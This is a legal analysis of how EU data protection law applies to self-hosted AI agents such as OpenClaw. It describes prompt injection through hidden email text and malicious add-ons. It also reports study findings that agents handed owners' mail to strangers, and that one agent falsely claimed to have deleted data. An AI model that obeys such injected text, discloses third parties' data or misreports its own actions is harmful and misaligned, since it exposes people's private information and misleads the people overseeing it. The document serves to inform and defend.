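# How data protection law applies to autonomous personal AI agents

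## Personal agents and the basic rules of data protection

A personal AI agent is software built on a language model that acts for one person through that person's accounts, files and programs. It can sort an inbox, answer mail, book a flight or fill in a form on a website, often without asking before each step. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from the Spanish data protection regulator (AEPD), gives a wider definition that covers any AI system that uses language models to meet a goal. Some personal agents run as a service on a company's servers. Others, such as the open-source agent OpenClaw, are self-hosted, meaning they run on a computer or rented server that the user controls.

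The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's general law on information about people. It has applied since 25 May 2018, to individuals as well as to companies and public bodies. Personal agents raise a problem under the GDPR because much of the information in a user's mailbox is about other people, who wrote to the user or whom someone else wrote about. These people never agreed to the use of the agent and seldom know that it exists.

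### How a self-hosted agent moves data

Take an ordinary email. A friend writes to the agent's user that her brother has had a stroke and is in hospital.

The agent that will read this email relies on a language model but is distinct from it. The model produces text, and the agent is a control loop around it, as the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka explains in *Components of A Coding Agent*. In a self-hosted agent, the loop runs on the user's machine, while the model usually runs in the data centre of a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The user chooses the provider, and *Viral AI, Invisible Risks*, an analysis of OpenClaw by the security company Trend Micro, gives ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples.

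The program is of little use without access to accounts, and OpenClaw suggests connecting Gmail and automating summaries as a good first project. When the software magazine ShiftMag tested OpenClaw in *I Tried to Get OpenClaw to Betray Me*, the mail add-on requested permission to read, send and modify email. Each permission covered every email in the account, and Google offered no narrower option. The agent can therefore open the friend's email, as well as emails that other people sent years before the user installed it.

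OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the steps of a single run in order: receiving a message, assembling the context, calling the model, executing tools, and saving. If the user asks whether anything urgent came in overnight, the program combines its standing instructions, some memory files, the conversation so far and the new question into one text and sends it to the model. The model cannot open a mailbox, so it returns a request to use the mail tool, which the program on the user's machine carries out. The program then sends the fetched emails to the model in a second call so that the model can write the summary. That second call transfers the news of the brother's stroke from the user's machine to the model provider.

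"Self-hosted" describes only where the program runs and keeps its own files. OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* explains that sessions, memory and settings stay on the host machine, while prompts go to the model provider and the chat platforms store messages on their own servers. Users often talk to the agent through these platforms. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and the others all connect to one process, so if a user requests a summary in Slack, what a friend wrote by email can end up on Slack's servers. Anthropic similarly describes its coding agent, Claude Code, as running locally and sending all prompts and model outputs over the network. Encryption protects them in transit, but the provider still receives the text.

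A user can avoid sending prompts to a model provider by running a model on the same machine as the agent. Messages sent through a chat platform still pass through that platform's servers. The OpenClaw Foundation, which looks after the software, receives very little data in either case. By default, the program sends it a daily update check containing the version number and some technical details of the machine. OpenClaw states that no prompts or messages are sent to the Foundation. The companies that receive prompts and messages are therefore separate from the body that publishes the software.

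Add-ons create more ways for data to leave the system. OpenClaw has "skills", which are instructions in text files that the model reads, and plug-ins, which are code that runs inside the loop. A plug-in can attach to incoming and outgoing messages, to the results of each tool, or to the full list of messages at the end of a run, and at any of these points it can read the friend's email. TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about* reports that Cisco's security researchers found a third-party skill that sent data out without the user's knowledge. This single case doesn't show how common such skills are. Trend Micro also mentions malicious skills in OpenClaw's public hub.

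OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files: one for the user's preferences and relationships, one for lasting facts, and a dated file of notes for each day. Before the program condenses a long conversation, it silently prompts the model to save whatever seems important, without anyone having to ask. A scheduled job later scores the notes and moves some into long-term memory. The job leaves out material from untrusted sources, but it can include notes that the agent wrote itself. Both functions are on by default. A line such as "brother had a stroke, ask how he is" can therefore end up in a file without anyone having decided to keep a health record, and go back to the model provider whenever the program loads that file. The search function finds notes by meaning, using numerical representations of text called embeddings. By default these come from OpenAI, so notes may be sent there even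 if the user chose another company's model.

The agent also leaves by-products on the machine. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists transcripts with private messages and tool output, logs with web addresses and summaries of what each tool did, access tokens, and working folders that accumulate copies of files. Any program or person with access to the disk can read the transcripts. OpenClaw recommends encrypting the disk and deleting old transcripts if the user does not need them for long, which leaves the retention period to the user. It also recommends backing up the memory files to a private repository, for example on GitHub, which puts another copy on another company's servers. Deleting the friend's email from the mailbox does not delete any of these copies.

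### The vocabulary of the GDPR

The GDPR refined a 1995 EU directive that few companies obeyed, because the fines were small. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) says the GDPR starts by presuming that handling personal data is illegal unless it has a sound basis. Many people expect the reverse, that whatever the law does not forbid is allowed.

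The *General Data Protection Regulation* (EUR-Lex, 2016) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, called the data subject. The information need not be secret or sensitive, or include the person's name. The email about the stroke has at least two data subjects, the friend and her brother, whom a reader can identify through her. Processing is nearly anything one can do with such data, including collecting, storing, consulting, using, passing on and erasing it. An agent therefore processes personal data when it fetches the email, sends it to a model or writes a note about it, even if no human ever looks.

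The law places duties on controllers and processors. A controller determines, alone or jointly with others, the purposes and means of the processing, a brief definition that courts and regulators have had to interpret. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. A private individual can be either, but Article 2(2)(c) exempts an individual's "purely personal or household activity" from the regulation entirely.

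Article 4(10) excludes data subjects from its definition of "third party". The friend and her brother are therefore not third parties in the legal sense, although in ordinary speech the term covers people other than the user when the agent handles their data.

A controller needs one of the six grounds in Article 6 to process personal data lawfully. These are consent, a contract with the data subject, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests that the data subject's interests do not override. Consent has to come from the data subject, so a user who clicks "agree" while installing an agent consents only for themselves. Article 9 also forbids processing special category data, including data on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent.

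Article 5 sets out the principles that govern all processing within the law's scope:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: the controller has a legal ground, treats people fairly and is open with them about what happens to their data.
- Purpose limitation: the controller collects data for specified purposes and does not go on to use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes.
- Data minimisation: the controller handles only the data that the purpose requires.
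- Accuracy: the controller keeps data correct and, where necessary, up to date, and erases or corrects errors without delay.
- Storage limitation: the controller keeps data in a form that identifies people no longer than the purpose requires.
- Integrity and confidentiality: the controller protects data against unauthorised use and against accidental loss or damage.
- Accountability: the controller answers for all of the above and must be able to demonstrate compliance.

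These principles still apply when the data subject has consented, as Hoofnagle and colleagues point out. Some of them fit badly with how agents work. Data minimisation is hard to reconcile with a permission that covers every email in a mailbox, and storage limitation with transcripts that accumulate until somebody thinks to prune them.

### Supervisory authorities and fines

Every member state has at least one independent supervisory authority that enforces the GDPR, such as the Dutch AP, the Spanish AEPD, the Irish DPC and the Italian Garante. Together, the authorities form the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues common guidelines. When processing crosses borders, the authority in the country of the company's main EU establishment takes the lead. The United Kingdom has an amended version of the law, the UK GDPR, and its own regulator, the ICO.

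Any data subject can complain to an authority free of charge. If the authority does not handle the complaint, or does not update the complainant within three months, the complainant can go to court. Authorities can also investigate without a complaint. GDPR.eu's *Art. 58 GDPR Powers* lists their investigative powers, which include ordering a controller or processor to hand over information, auditing it, obtaining access to all the personal data they need and entering its premises. ISW Legal's *Article 58 Powers of the supervisory authority* summarises the corrective powers, which range from warnings and reprimands to orders, bans on processing and fines. Nearly all of these powers can be used only against a controller or processor, and software that thousands of people run on their own machines has no obvious one.

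Article 83 sets two ceilings for fines. The maximum is €10 million or, for an undertaking (roughly, a business), 2% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, for breaches of the more organisational duties, such as security, breach notification and impact assessment. It rises to €20 million or 4% for breaches of the basic principles, data subjects' rights or the rules on transfers outside the EU, and for disobeying an authority's order. At both levels, the fixed sum is the limit unless turnover exceeds €500 million. Fines must be proportionate, and the authority must consider factors such as the number of people affected, the kind of data, and whether the infringement was intentional or negligent. Separately from any fine, people who suffer damage can claim compensation. If several controllers or processors share responsibility for the damage, each is liable for all of it and can recover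 the others' shares afterwards.

Parts of the regulation may soon change. The Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (21 October 2026) announced the member states' position on a package that would simplify the rules on data protection, privacy and cyber reporting. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council wants to keep the present definition of personal data. The Council's position is a mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament, and the existing text applies until the two institutions agree on a new one.

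### Anna's mailbox

A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. An attacker can therefore give it commands in an email, which is called prompt injection. Blocking strangers from the chat does not prevent this, because the commands arrive in the email.

How often prompt injection succeeds depends on the model and the attacker. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks, in which 0.5% succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. The contest counted an attack only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user, so these rates exclude harmful actions left in plain view. A low success rate per attempt also protects less than it seems to, because attackers can easily send many emails. At 0.5%, an attacker making 200 independent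 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenClaw also cites published success rates above 80% for attackers who adapt to the defence.

Individual tests have had mixed results. ShiftMag's tester used white text at the bottom of an email to hide a request to send data out, and the model caught it. Kahadze's *OpenClaw at Work* describes a laboratory test by the security firm Promptfoo in which a malicious web page got an OpenClaw agent to read local documents and send unauthorised messages. It also matters whether a person has to approve each message. In Trend Micro's comparison, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent required the user's approval before sending an email, while OpenClaw did not enforce this step.

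Anna, an invented user, lives in Utrecht and runs an open-source agent on her home computer. The agent connects over the internet to a language model from a provider she chose. She has given it permission to read her whole mailbox and send mail from her address, and she has not turned on the option to approve each message. An email arrives that looks like a parcel notice. It also contains instructions, written in white letters on a white background below the notice, to forward a certain conversation to an outside address. The agent reads them while going through the new mail and forwards the conversation to a stranger, although Anna did not ask it to.

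In version A the mailbox is private, and the conversation names 12 of her friends and relatives.

In version B Anna is a self-employed physiotherapist who uses the mailbox for her practice, and the conversation contains health details of 40 patients.

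## The Dutch warning against OpenClaw

Anna's agent could well be OpenClaw. On 12 February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the AP, publicly warned people and organisations against using it and similar programs. OpenClaw was then less than three months old, and security researchers had found security holes in it and in the services around it in the previous weeks.

### How OpenClaw spread

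The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 as Warelay. By January he was calling it Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after trademark complaints from Anthropic, and OpenClaw three days later. Reports from those weeks therefore use different names for the same program.

OpenClaw spread quickly. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reports that it gained more than 85,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in about a week. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure curiosity better than use. By 2 March the count was 247,000, and in April the project claimed more than three million users worldwide, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026).

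Krebs on Security (2026) described such assistants as popular with developers and IT workers. Small businesses and freelancers also use OpenClaw to research prospective customers. Much of its use is therefore professional, which matters because the GDPR's household exemption covers only private activity. These users knew about the risks. On the day of the Dutch warning, Goldman (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that OpenClaw had won a devoted following even as it showed how reckless agents can be.

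Palo Alto Networks wrote that OpenClaw needs access to the system's root files, passwords and access keys, browser history and cookies, and every file and folder on the machine to work as designed. One of the project's maintainers warned that it was far too dangerous for anyone who could not use a command line.

### Malicious add-ons, open panels and leaked tokens

Researchers looked most closely at skills, the add-ons that anyone could publish on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. At the start of February, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then available and classed 341, about 12%, as malicious. It traced 335 of these to what appeared to be a single campaign. By 16 February, Koi's count had risen to 824, about 8% of the more than 10,700 skills then on the marketplace. Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, reports that another firm, Bitdefender,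 classed as malicious roughly 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks.

These figures count the skills available, not how many people installed them. A single campaign can also easily upload dozens of near-copies, inflating the malicious share. Still, 17 of the malicious skills in Koi's first audit posed as connections to Google services such as Gmail and Drive, the kind of skill someone like Anna would look for.

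Badly written skills leak data too. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) cites an audit by the security company Snyk, which found that 283 of 3,984 skills placed access keys, tokens or passwords in the text that the language model reads. If the model is hosted, that text goes to its provider.

Attackers may also get in through the control panel, a web page where users manage their agent. If a user leaves that page open to the internet without proper protection, a stranger who finds it may be able to take over the agent. The stranger's access then depends on which services the user has connected. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenClaw Exposes the Real Cybersecurity Risks of Agentic AI* lists email, calendars, chat applications, social media and browser sessions among the services that weaknesses in OpenClaw could expose.

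The largest number in the coverage, 1.5 million leaked tokens, comes from Moltbook, a separate social network for AI agents that another entrepreneur, Matt Schlicht, launched in January 2026. The security company Wiz reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that it found the network's database open to anyone. The database held 1.5 million authentication tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. A token gave control of an agent's Moltbook account but not access to its owner's mailbox. However, some of the private conversations contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys. Outsiders could also edit posts that thousands of agents would read, and could have planted instructions in them. Moltbook fixed the security flaws within about three hours of Wiz's first message.

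Credentials have also leaked from users' own machines, where an agent keeps in one folder data that a thief would otherwise have to gather from many programs. The OECD's *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data* (2026) records a case of malware stealing an OpenClaw user's configuration data, including credentials. ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw*, an advisory from Thailand's computer emergency team, credits the finding to the security firm Hudson Rock and adds that the stolen data can include encryption keys.

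Other incidents involved no attacker. ThaiCERT mentions an AI security employee at Meta who could not stop OpenClaw from deleting many of her emails. In February a computer science student discovered that his agent had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site for agents, and was screening matches there without his explicit direction. The news agency AFP found a profile on the same site that used a Malaysian model's photos without her consent.

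### The *Agents of Chaos* study

Most of these findings concern the software around the language model. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when other people simply talk to them. The paper has 38 authors, from Northeastern University, Harvard, MIT, Stanford, the Hebrew University and several other institutions.

They set up six OpenClaw agents. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Doug and Mira ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own isolated virtual machine, persistent memory, an email account and access to a server on the chat platform Discord, where its owner and others could message it. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

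A researcher told the agent Ash, which he did not own, that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned a file of 124 records with the sender, subject and internal number of each message, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text, Ash sent him the contents of nine emails that did not concern him.

Jarvis worked for a fictional owner. The researchers had planted a US Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details in the owner's mailbox. The agent refused when a non-owner asked for the Social Security number, but when he asked for the whole email, it sent everything unredacted. He then asked it to check its list of messages, and it produced 18 conversations, including one that contained a personal secret about a researcher.

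Ash also posted to Discord and Moltbook an account of its first week of sending emails, which named six researchers without their consent. When one of them objected, Ash removed the names from its memory files and told the researcher that the record was gone, although the names were still in the running conversation. In another test, Ash reset its mail program and reported that it had deleted a confidential email, but its owner could still see the email on the mail provider's website. A person who asks for erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR could get the same false assurance.

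Two smaller cases also affected people other than the requester. Doug refused to arrange a meeting with its owner but revealed the owner's private email address. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as Ash's owner got the agent to email its entire mailing list a fabricated accusation against a named person.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures occur and did not measure how often. Their set-up was riskier than an ordinary one because strangers could write to the agents directly and the agents could run any command. But the agents ran on separate machines, which is safer than running OpenClaw on a personal computer, where it can by default reach all local files, credentials and services. The agents also resisted some attacks. One rejected more than 14 variants of a fake administrator command, another refused to forge an email's sender, and Jarvis would not alter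 bank details in stored mail. Newer models have since replaced the two used in the study.

The disclosures by Ash and Jarvis are the most instructive for data protection because someone obtained the mail just by asking and giving a plausible reason, without malware or hidden text. Even a perfect filter against prompt injection would not have prevented this, since the agents had no reliable way to work out who was entitled to see what.

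### What the AP told the public

The AP's statement was titled, in translation, "AP warns of major security risks with AI agents such as OpenClaw". According to the Dutch trade publication Security Management, the AP issued it because OpenClaw had become popular so quickly. The AP said that open-source systems of this kind soon fall short of basic security requirements, and it named data leaks and account takeovers among the risks. PPC Land, a marketing news site, also lists unauthorised remote access to the user's computer. The AP said about one-fifth of plug-ins were malicious, close to Bitdefender's figure and well above Koi's.

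The AP linked these dangers to the full access that users give the program and to the lack of human approval for each step. MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the AP compared such an agent to a "Trojan horse".

The AP mainly advised keeping OpenClaw and similar experimental agents off systems that hold privacy-sensitive or confidential data. It addressed parents as well as users and organisations. In the AP's view, individual users remain responsible under the GDPR when they run such an agent, although the household exemption may mean that the GDPR does not apply to a purely private user. The AP also called for clarification that such agents fall under the EU's AI Act.

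The emphasis on open source is the weakest part of the AP's reasoning. A closed-source agent with the same model and permissions would be just as prone to obeying instructions in a stranger's email. OpenClaw's defaults and lightly moderated marketplace set it apart. The advice to keep it away from sensitive data follows from the access it has, whatever its licence.

### Public advice or a formal warning?

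PPC Land called the statement a "formal warning". That phrase suggests Article 58(2)(a) of the GDPR, which lets an authority warn a controller or processor that its intended processing is likely to infringe the regulation. Such a warning needs a specific addressee and a planned processing operation. The AP's statement had neither, because the AP was addressing everyone who might install a certain type of software and did not assess any particular use of it.

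The way the statement was published supports this reading. A Dutch government document later cited it in a footnote, and the copy of that document on 1848, a Dutch political information service, gives the statement's address as a page in the news section of the AP's website. MLex, a legal news service, filed it as an "Official Statement". The confusion may come from the Dutch verb *waarschuwen*, which is both the everyday word for "warn" and the word used in the Dutch text of Article 58(2)(a).

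The statement is therefore public advice. It is based on Article 57 of the GDPR, which requires data protection authorities to raise public awareness of the risks of processing and to make controllers and processors aware of their obligations. Article 58(3)(b) also allows authorities to issue opinions to the public on their own initiative.

Because the warning was only public advice, ignoring it does not in itself break the law, and companies had no decision they could challenge in court. The warning may still affect a later fine, because authorities consider negligence when setting the amount. A medical practice that connected OpenClaw to its patient files after February 2026 would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen a leak.

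### Could a default installation meet Article 32?

Article 32 requires controllers and processors to take technical and organisational measures that ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk". What counts as appropriate depends on the technology available, what the measures would cost, what the controller or processor does with the data and why, and how likely and how severe the harm to people would be. The article gives four examples of measures, to be used where appropriate:

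- pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) and encryption;
- the ability to keep systems confidential, intact, available and resilient;
- the ability to restore data promptly after an incident;
- a process for regularly testing whether the measures work.

The duty does not require perfect security. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, that a leak does not by itself prove that the security measures were inadequate, but that the controller has to prove they were adequate. If an agent leaks data, then, the test is whether its user had adequate measures in place beforehand.

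Version B of the example, Anna's physiotherapy practice, is not a household activity. The mailbox is full of patients' health data, anyone can write to it, and the agent can send mail from it. The risk is serious, and it was well known after the findings of early 2026.

Her default installation does little to reduce the risk. Nobody approves outgoing mail, the agent can reach files and credentials that it does not need for sorting messages, and transcripts with patients' details pile up on a disk that she may not have encrypted. She has no routine for testing any of this. The obvious improvements are inexpensive. She could require approval for every outgoing message, give the agent read-only access, run it on a separate machine and install no skills from strangers. Because Article 32 weighs the cost of security measures against the risk, her installation would almost certainly fail the test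 without them.

Paragraph 4 of the article was not written with such software in mind. It requires a controller to ensure that any natural person acting under its authority processes data only on its instructions. An agent is not a natural person, so the paragraph does not apply to it directly, but the general duty in paragraph 1 still covers the risk that an agent will follow someone else's instructions.

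It is harder to say whether Anna could comply after making all those improvements. Shapira and colleagues regard prompt injection as a structural feature of language models that no setting can remove. Data can also leak without an outgoing email for her to approve. Digital Watch's *Security warning issued over OpenClaw AI agent* reports that link previews in messaging apps can carry data to a malicious website. Article 32 requires only appropriate measures, and ordinary email is not perfectly safe either, but ordinary email software does not act on instructions in a message. With health data, the safer reading is that the agent should have no access to the patients' messages, which is also the effect of the AP's advice.

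The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens tells organisations in its data breach report, *Datalekkenrapportage 2025*, that collecting less data and respecting retention periods limits the damage when a leak happens. An agent with access only to the practice's appointment requests can't leak the practice's other data.

Using OpenClaw for a different task could comply with Article 32. A copy on a spare computer that checks train times and has no access to anyone's mail poses hardly any risk to other people. Article 32 applies to a particular controller's use of a program, so the AP could not have declared OpenClaw itself to be in breach of it.

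### What the project and the government did

OpenClaw's known responses address the security findings, not the AP. SecurityWeek credits the project with quick repairs in January. On 29 January, the project patched a flaw that let an attacker run code on a user's machine after a single click. The firm Depthfirst disclosed the flaw three days later. Researchers soon found the patch incomplete, and the next version fixed the rest. After Koi's audit, Steinberger added a function for reporting suspicious skills, according to the security company Secure Blink, and the project partnered with the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. Both steps came before the AP's statement. On 14 February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would look after the software.

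The Dutch government took longer to respond. On 6 February, Zwinkels, a Christian Democrat member of parliament, asked the government about OpenClaw after a newspaper article in which experts called it a disaster waiting to happen. State Secretary Aerdts of the economics ministry answered on 29 April, in *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)* (Tweede Kamer, 2026). Aerdts shared the experts' concerns, including that users can hardly see where their data go and that it becomes unclear who is responsible for what an assistant does. Aerdts advised people to be very restrained with experimental agents such as OpenClaw and, like the AP, advised against using them on systems with privacy-sensitive or confidential data.

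Aerdts announced no ban or new law, answering that the AI Act already regulates such assistants in several ways, depending on their use and the underlying model. Public bodies must carry out an impact assessment before they use generative AI, including agents. A 2025 government survey had found no sign that they often used autonomous assistants. China went further, moving in March to restrict the use of OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks.

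The software changed most on 30 August 2026, when the OpenClaw Foundation released version 2.0. ThreatCluster's *OpenClaw 2.0 Update Enhances Security Controls Amid Scrutiny* (2026) describes better handling of passwords and keys and stronger isolation between parts of the system. The technology site The Register, however, found that the new store for passwords and keys did not encrypt them on disk, and that the sandbox, which confines untrusted code to a closed-off area, was still off by default. Installation had become faster and easier. A physiotherapist who installed version 2.0 and accepted its defaults would still have to do most of the work that Article 32 requires.

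## When a private user falls outside the law

As a physiotherapist, Anna has to secure her agent under Article 32. In version A, where the mailbox is private, she may have no GDPR duties, because the regulation exempts household activity. Without the exemption, she would need a legal ground for every message the agent reads and an Article 9 exception whenever a friend mentions an illness, and she would generally have to inform the people whose data the agent handles. If the exemption applies, the 12 friends and relatives in the forwarded conversation also have no GDPR rights against her, such as the right to see the agent's notes about them or have them erased.

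### The wording of the exemption

Under Article 2(2)(c) (*CHAPTER I General provisions*), the GDPR does not apply to processing "by a natural person in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Companies and associations can't rely on this exemption, however private the data. The GDPR has no lighter set of duties for private people, so the exemption applies in full or not at all. The UK GDPR has the same exemption in nearly the same words.

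Recital 18 explains the exemption. Recitals are the non-binding numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret the articles. gdpr-info.eu's *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities* describes a personal or household activity as one with "no connection to a professional or commercial activity". Such activities "could include correspondence and the holding of addresses, or social networking and online activity" in a private context. The regulation still applies to controllers or processors that "provide the means" for private processing.

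The 1995 directive contained the exemption in the same words, and its recital 12 gave correspondence and address records as examples. The GDPR added the references to social networking and to those who provide the means of processing personal data.

### Four cases before the Court of Justice

The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) defined the limits of the exemption in four cases about private individuals. All four concern the 1995 directive, but they remain the natural guide to Article 2(2)(c) because it kept the directive's wording.

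The CJEU's *Lindqvist* (2003) concerned Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish maintenance worker and parish catechist. In 1998 she used her home computer to set up web pages for parishioners preparing for confirmation. The pages described her and 18 colleagues with mild humor, often gave their family circumstances and telephone numbers, and mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time. Lindqvist had not asked her colleagues first, and she removed the pages as soon as she learned that some objected. A district court still fined her 4,000 kronor (about €450, according to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01*, 2003).

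In *Lindqvist*, the CJEU held that the exemption covers only activities in the course of people's private or family life, and that this was "clearly not the case" when someone published data on the internet for an indefinite number of people. The court rejected Lindqvist's argument that EU law did not cover people who made web pages as a leisure activity without seeking profit, and her charitable motive made no difference.

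EU Law Radar's *Case C-212/13, Ryneš* reproduces a 2014 judgment about a home security camera whose recordings only the owner could access. Strangers had attacked the home of František Ryneš, a Czech man, and broken his windows several times. He fixed a camera under the eaves that filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. It had no monitor for live viewing and recorded over old material when the disk was full. When someone shot at a window with a catapult, the recording helped identify two suspects. One of them questioned whether the camera was legal, and the Czech data protection office fined Ryneš, as the CJEU notes in its press release *Judgment in Case C-212/13* (2014).

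Before the ruling, practice differed between countries, and the British regulator had treated cameras used to guard against burglars as exempt. The CJEU reasoned that exceptions to a fundamental right must be narrow and that the directive exempted only "purely" personal activity. A camera that covers a public space, even partially, is "directed outwards from the private setting" of its owner, so the exemption does not apply. The passage most helpful to the private user of a mail agent in any of the four cases is also in this judgment, where the CJEU confirmed that correspondence and address books remain purely personal even if they incidentally concern other people's private lives.

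The CJEU's *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018) concerned notes that Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took while preaching door to door. The notes could include names, addresses, religious beliefs and family circumstances. The preachers used them as a memory aid for later visits, without the knowledge of the people they had visited. The referring Finnish court pointed out that the notes were more than address book entries, since they contained sensitive data about strangers.

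The CJEU reached a similar result by different reasoning. It held that "personal or household" describes the activity of the person who processes the data, whoever the data are about. An activity falls outside the exemption if its purpose is to make data accessible to an unrestricted number of people, or if it extends even partially to a public space. Preaching is by its nature directed at people outside the preacher's private life, and its protection under freedom of religion did not bring it within the exemption. The preachers also passed some data to their congregations, which kept lists of people who did not want visits, and the CJEU considered that this opened the data to a potentially unlimited number of people. Because a congregation has a limited membership, this suggests that a person can lose the exemption even when sharing data only within a closed group.

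In the CJEU's *Buivids* (2019), a Latvian man, Sergejs Buivids, filmed police officers while he was making a statement at a police station. He posted the video on YouTube and said he wanted to draw attention to unlawful conduct by the police. The CJEU held that even a single recording counts as processing and that police officers on duty have data protection rights too. The household exemption did not apply because Buivids had published the video without restricting access, so an indefinite number of people could see it.

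A person who loses the exemption has to comply with data protection law, but the activity can still be legal. Ryneš could still argue that he had a legitimate interest in protecting his family and property. The law also has separate exceptions for journalism, and the CJEU left it to the Latvian court to decide whether Buivids had acted solely for journalistic purposes.

### What decides whether a use is private

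The outcome depends on how far the activity reaches beyond the user's own private life and how many people can see the data. Either factor can take the user outside the exemption. Ryneš lost because his camera pointed at the street, even though he kept the recordings to himself until he gave them to the police. Lindqvist worked at home on her own computer, but the exemption did not cover her web pages because anyone could open them. The CJEU has not said how many viewers make data public. In *Lindqvist* and *Buivids*, it relied on the fact that nobody controlled who could see the data.

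The exemption also doesn't cover uses of data connected to work. This limit comes from recital 18, not from the four cases, in which nobody was running a business. In *What is the household exemption?*, the Irish Data Protection Commission combines the two limits and says the exemption applies as long as nobody uses the data in connection with a professional or commercial activity or makes them publicly available.

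The exemption does not depend on how sensitive the data is. In *Lindqvist*, the CJEU classed a reference to a colleague's injured foot as health data, but that played no part in its reasoning on the exemption. Emailing about a friend's stroke can therefore still be a purely private activity.

### Anna's two mailboxes

In version A, Anna's agent sorts and answers private mail. The law lists correspondence as an example of a household activity, even though it necessarily contains information about other people, so she has a good claim to the exemption.

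An agent that sends messages to a model provider takes them outside the user's private setting, but this need not end the household exemption. Webmail also sits on a company's servers, and recital 18 refers to companies that supply the means for household processing. Sending messages to a provider that processes them to deliver a service is also very different from making them available to an indefinite number of readers. If sending data to such a company ended the exemption, very little online activity would still qualify, although the recital expressly mentions it.

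The agent's memory is a harder case. An address book holds what its owner chose to write down, while an agent may build up notes on the health, relationships and moods of everyone who writes to Anna. Under *Ryneš*, the exemption covers correspondence that concerns other people "incidentally". Notes that help Anna remember whose brother is in hospital probably meet that description, since they serve her own friendships. But if she told the agent to collect everything it could find about a former partner, that person's private life would be the object of the activity, and a court that reads the exemption narrowly could refuse to apply it.

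Version B has a link to work, so the GDPR applies in full, even though the agent runs on her home computer and she has no employees.

### Public posts, strangers and mixed mail

Suppose Anna's agent writes about her week on its public social media account, naming her friends. Under *Lindqvist* and *Buivids*, the exemption does not cover these posts. A post that only a dozen friends can read is different, since recital 18 includes social networking among possible personal or household activities. Large groups that nominally restrict access but admit almost anyone fall between the two. The cases do not require the rest of her mailbox to lose the exemption because of one public post. The better view is that the law covers the publication and the steps the agent took to prepare it.

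Whether Anna approved the text matters less. If she gave an agent a public account and told it to post, the purpose of the activity was publication, even if she never saw the sentence about her friend's divorce.

An agent that writes to strangers can still be engaged in private correspondence, because recital 18 does not limit correspondence to people the user already knows. Anna can therefore stay within the exemption when her agent answers buyers for her old bicycle. If she buys and resells bicycles every week, she falls outside it because the correspondence is connected to a commercial activity.

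The exemption becomes doubtful, even before any data has leaked, if strangers can question the agent and it can search Anna's mailbox to reply, as Ash did in *Agents of Chaos*. This set-up resembles an open web page more than an exchange of letters, because anyone who finds the agent can ask it for data. In favour of the exemption, Anna did not set up the agent to publish her mail, and a chat channel is not obviously a "public space" like the footpath in *Ryneš*. However, the CJEU requires the exemption to be read narrowly.

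Many self-employed people use one email address for everything. If Anna's patients and her sister write to the same mailbox, one could assess each operation separately. The agent's reply to her sister would be exempt, and its reply to a patient would fall under the GDPR. That fits the wording of the exemption, which refers to the activity in the course of which the processing takes place. This approach works for separate replies but not for much of what an agent does. A morning summary of all new mail combines a patient's complaint and a family birthday in one text, and the agent's memory files may hold both. An activity that is partly professional is not "purely" personal, and the law sets no threshold below which the professional part stops counting.

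It is therefore safer to assume that the GDPR covers everything the agent does in a mixed mailbox. The sister would then have rights against Anna that she would not have if Anna kept two mailboxes. Separate accounts help only if the agent also keeps a separate memory for each, because an agent with access to both could otherwise carry a patient's details from one to the other.

### Can a leak end the exemption?

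None of the four judgments concerns an accident like the forwarded conversation in version A. Lindqvist and Buivids published deliberately, and Ryneš aimed his camera himself.

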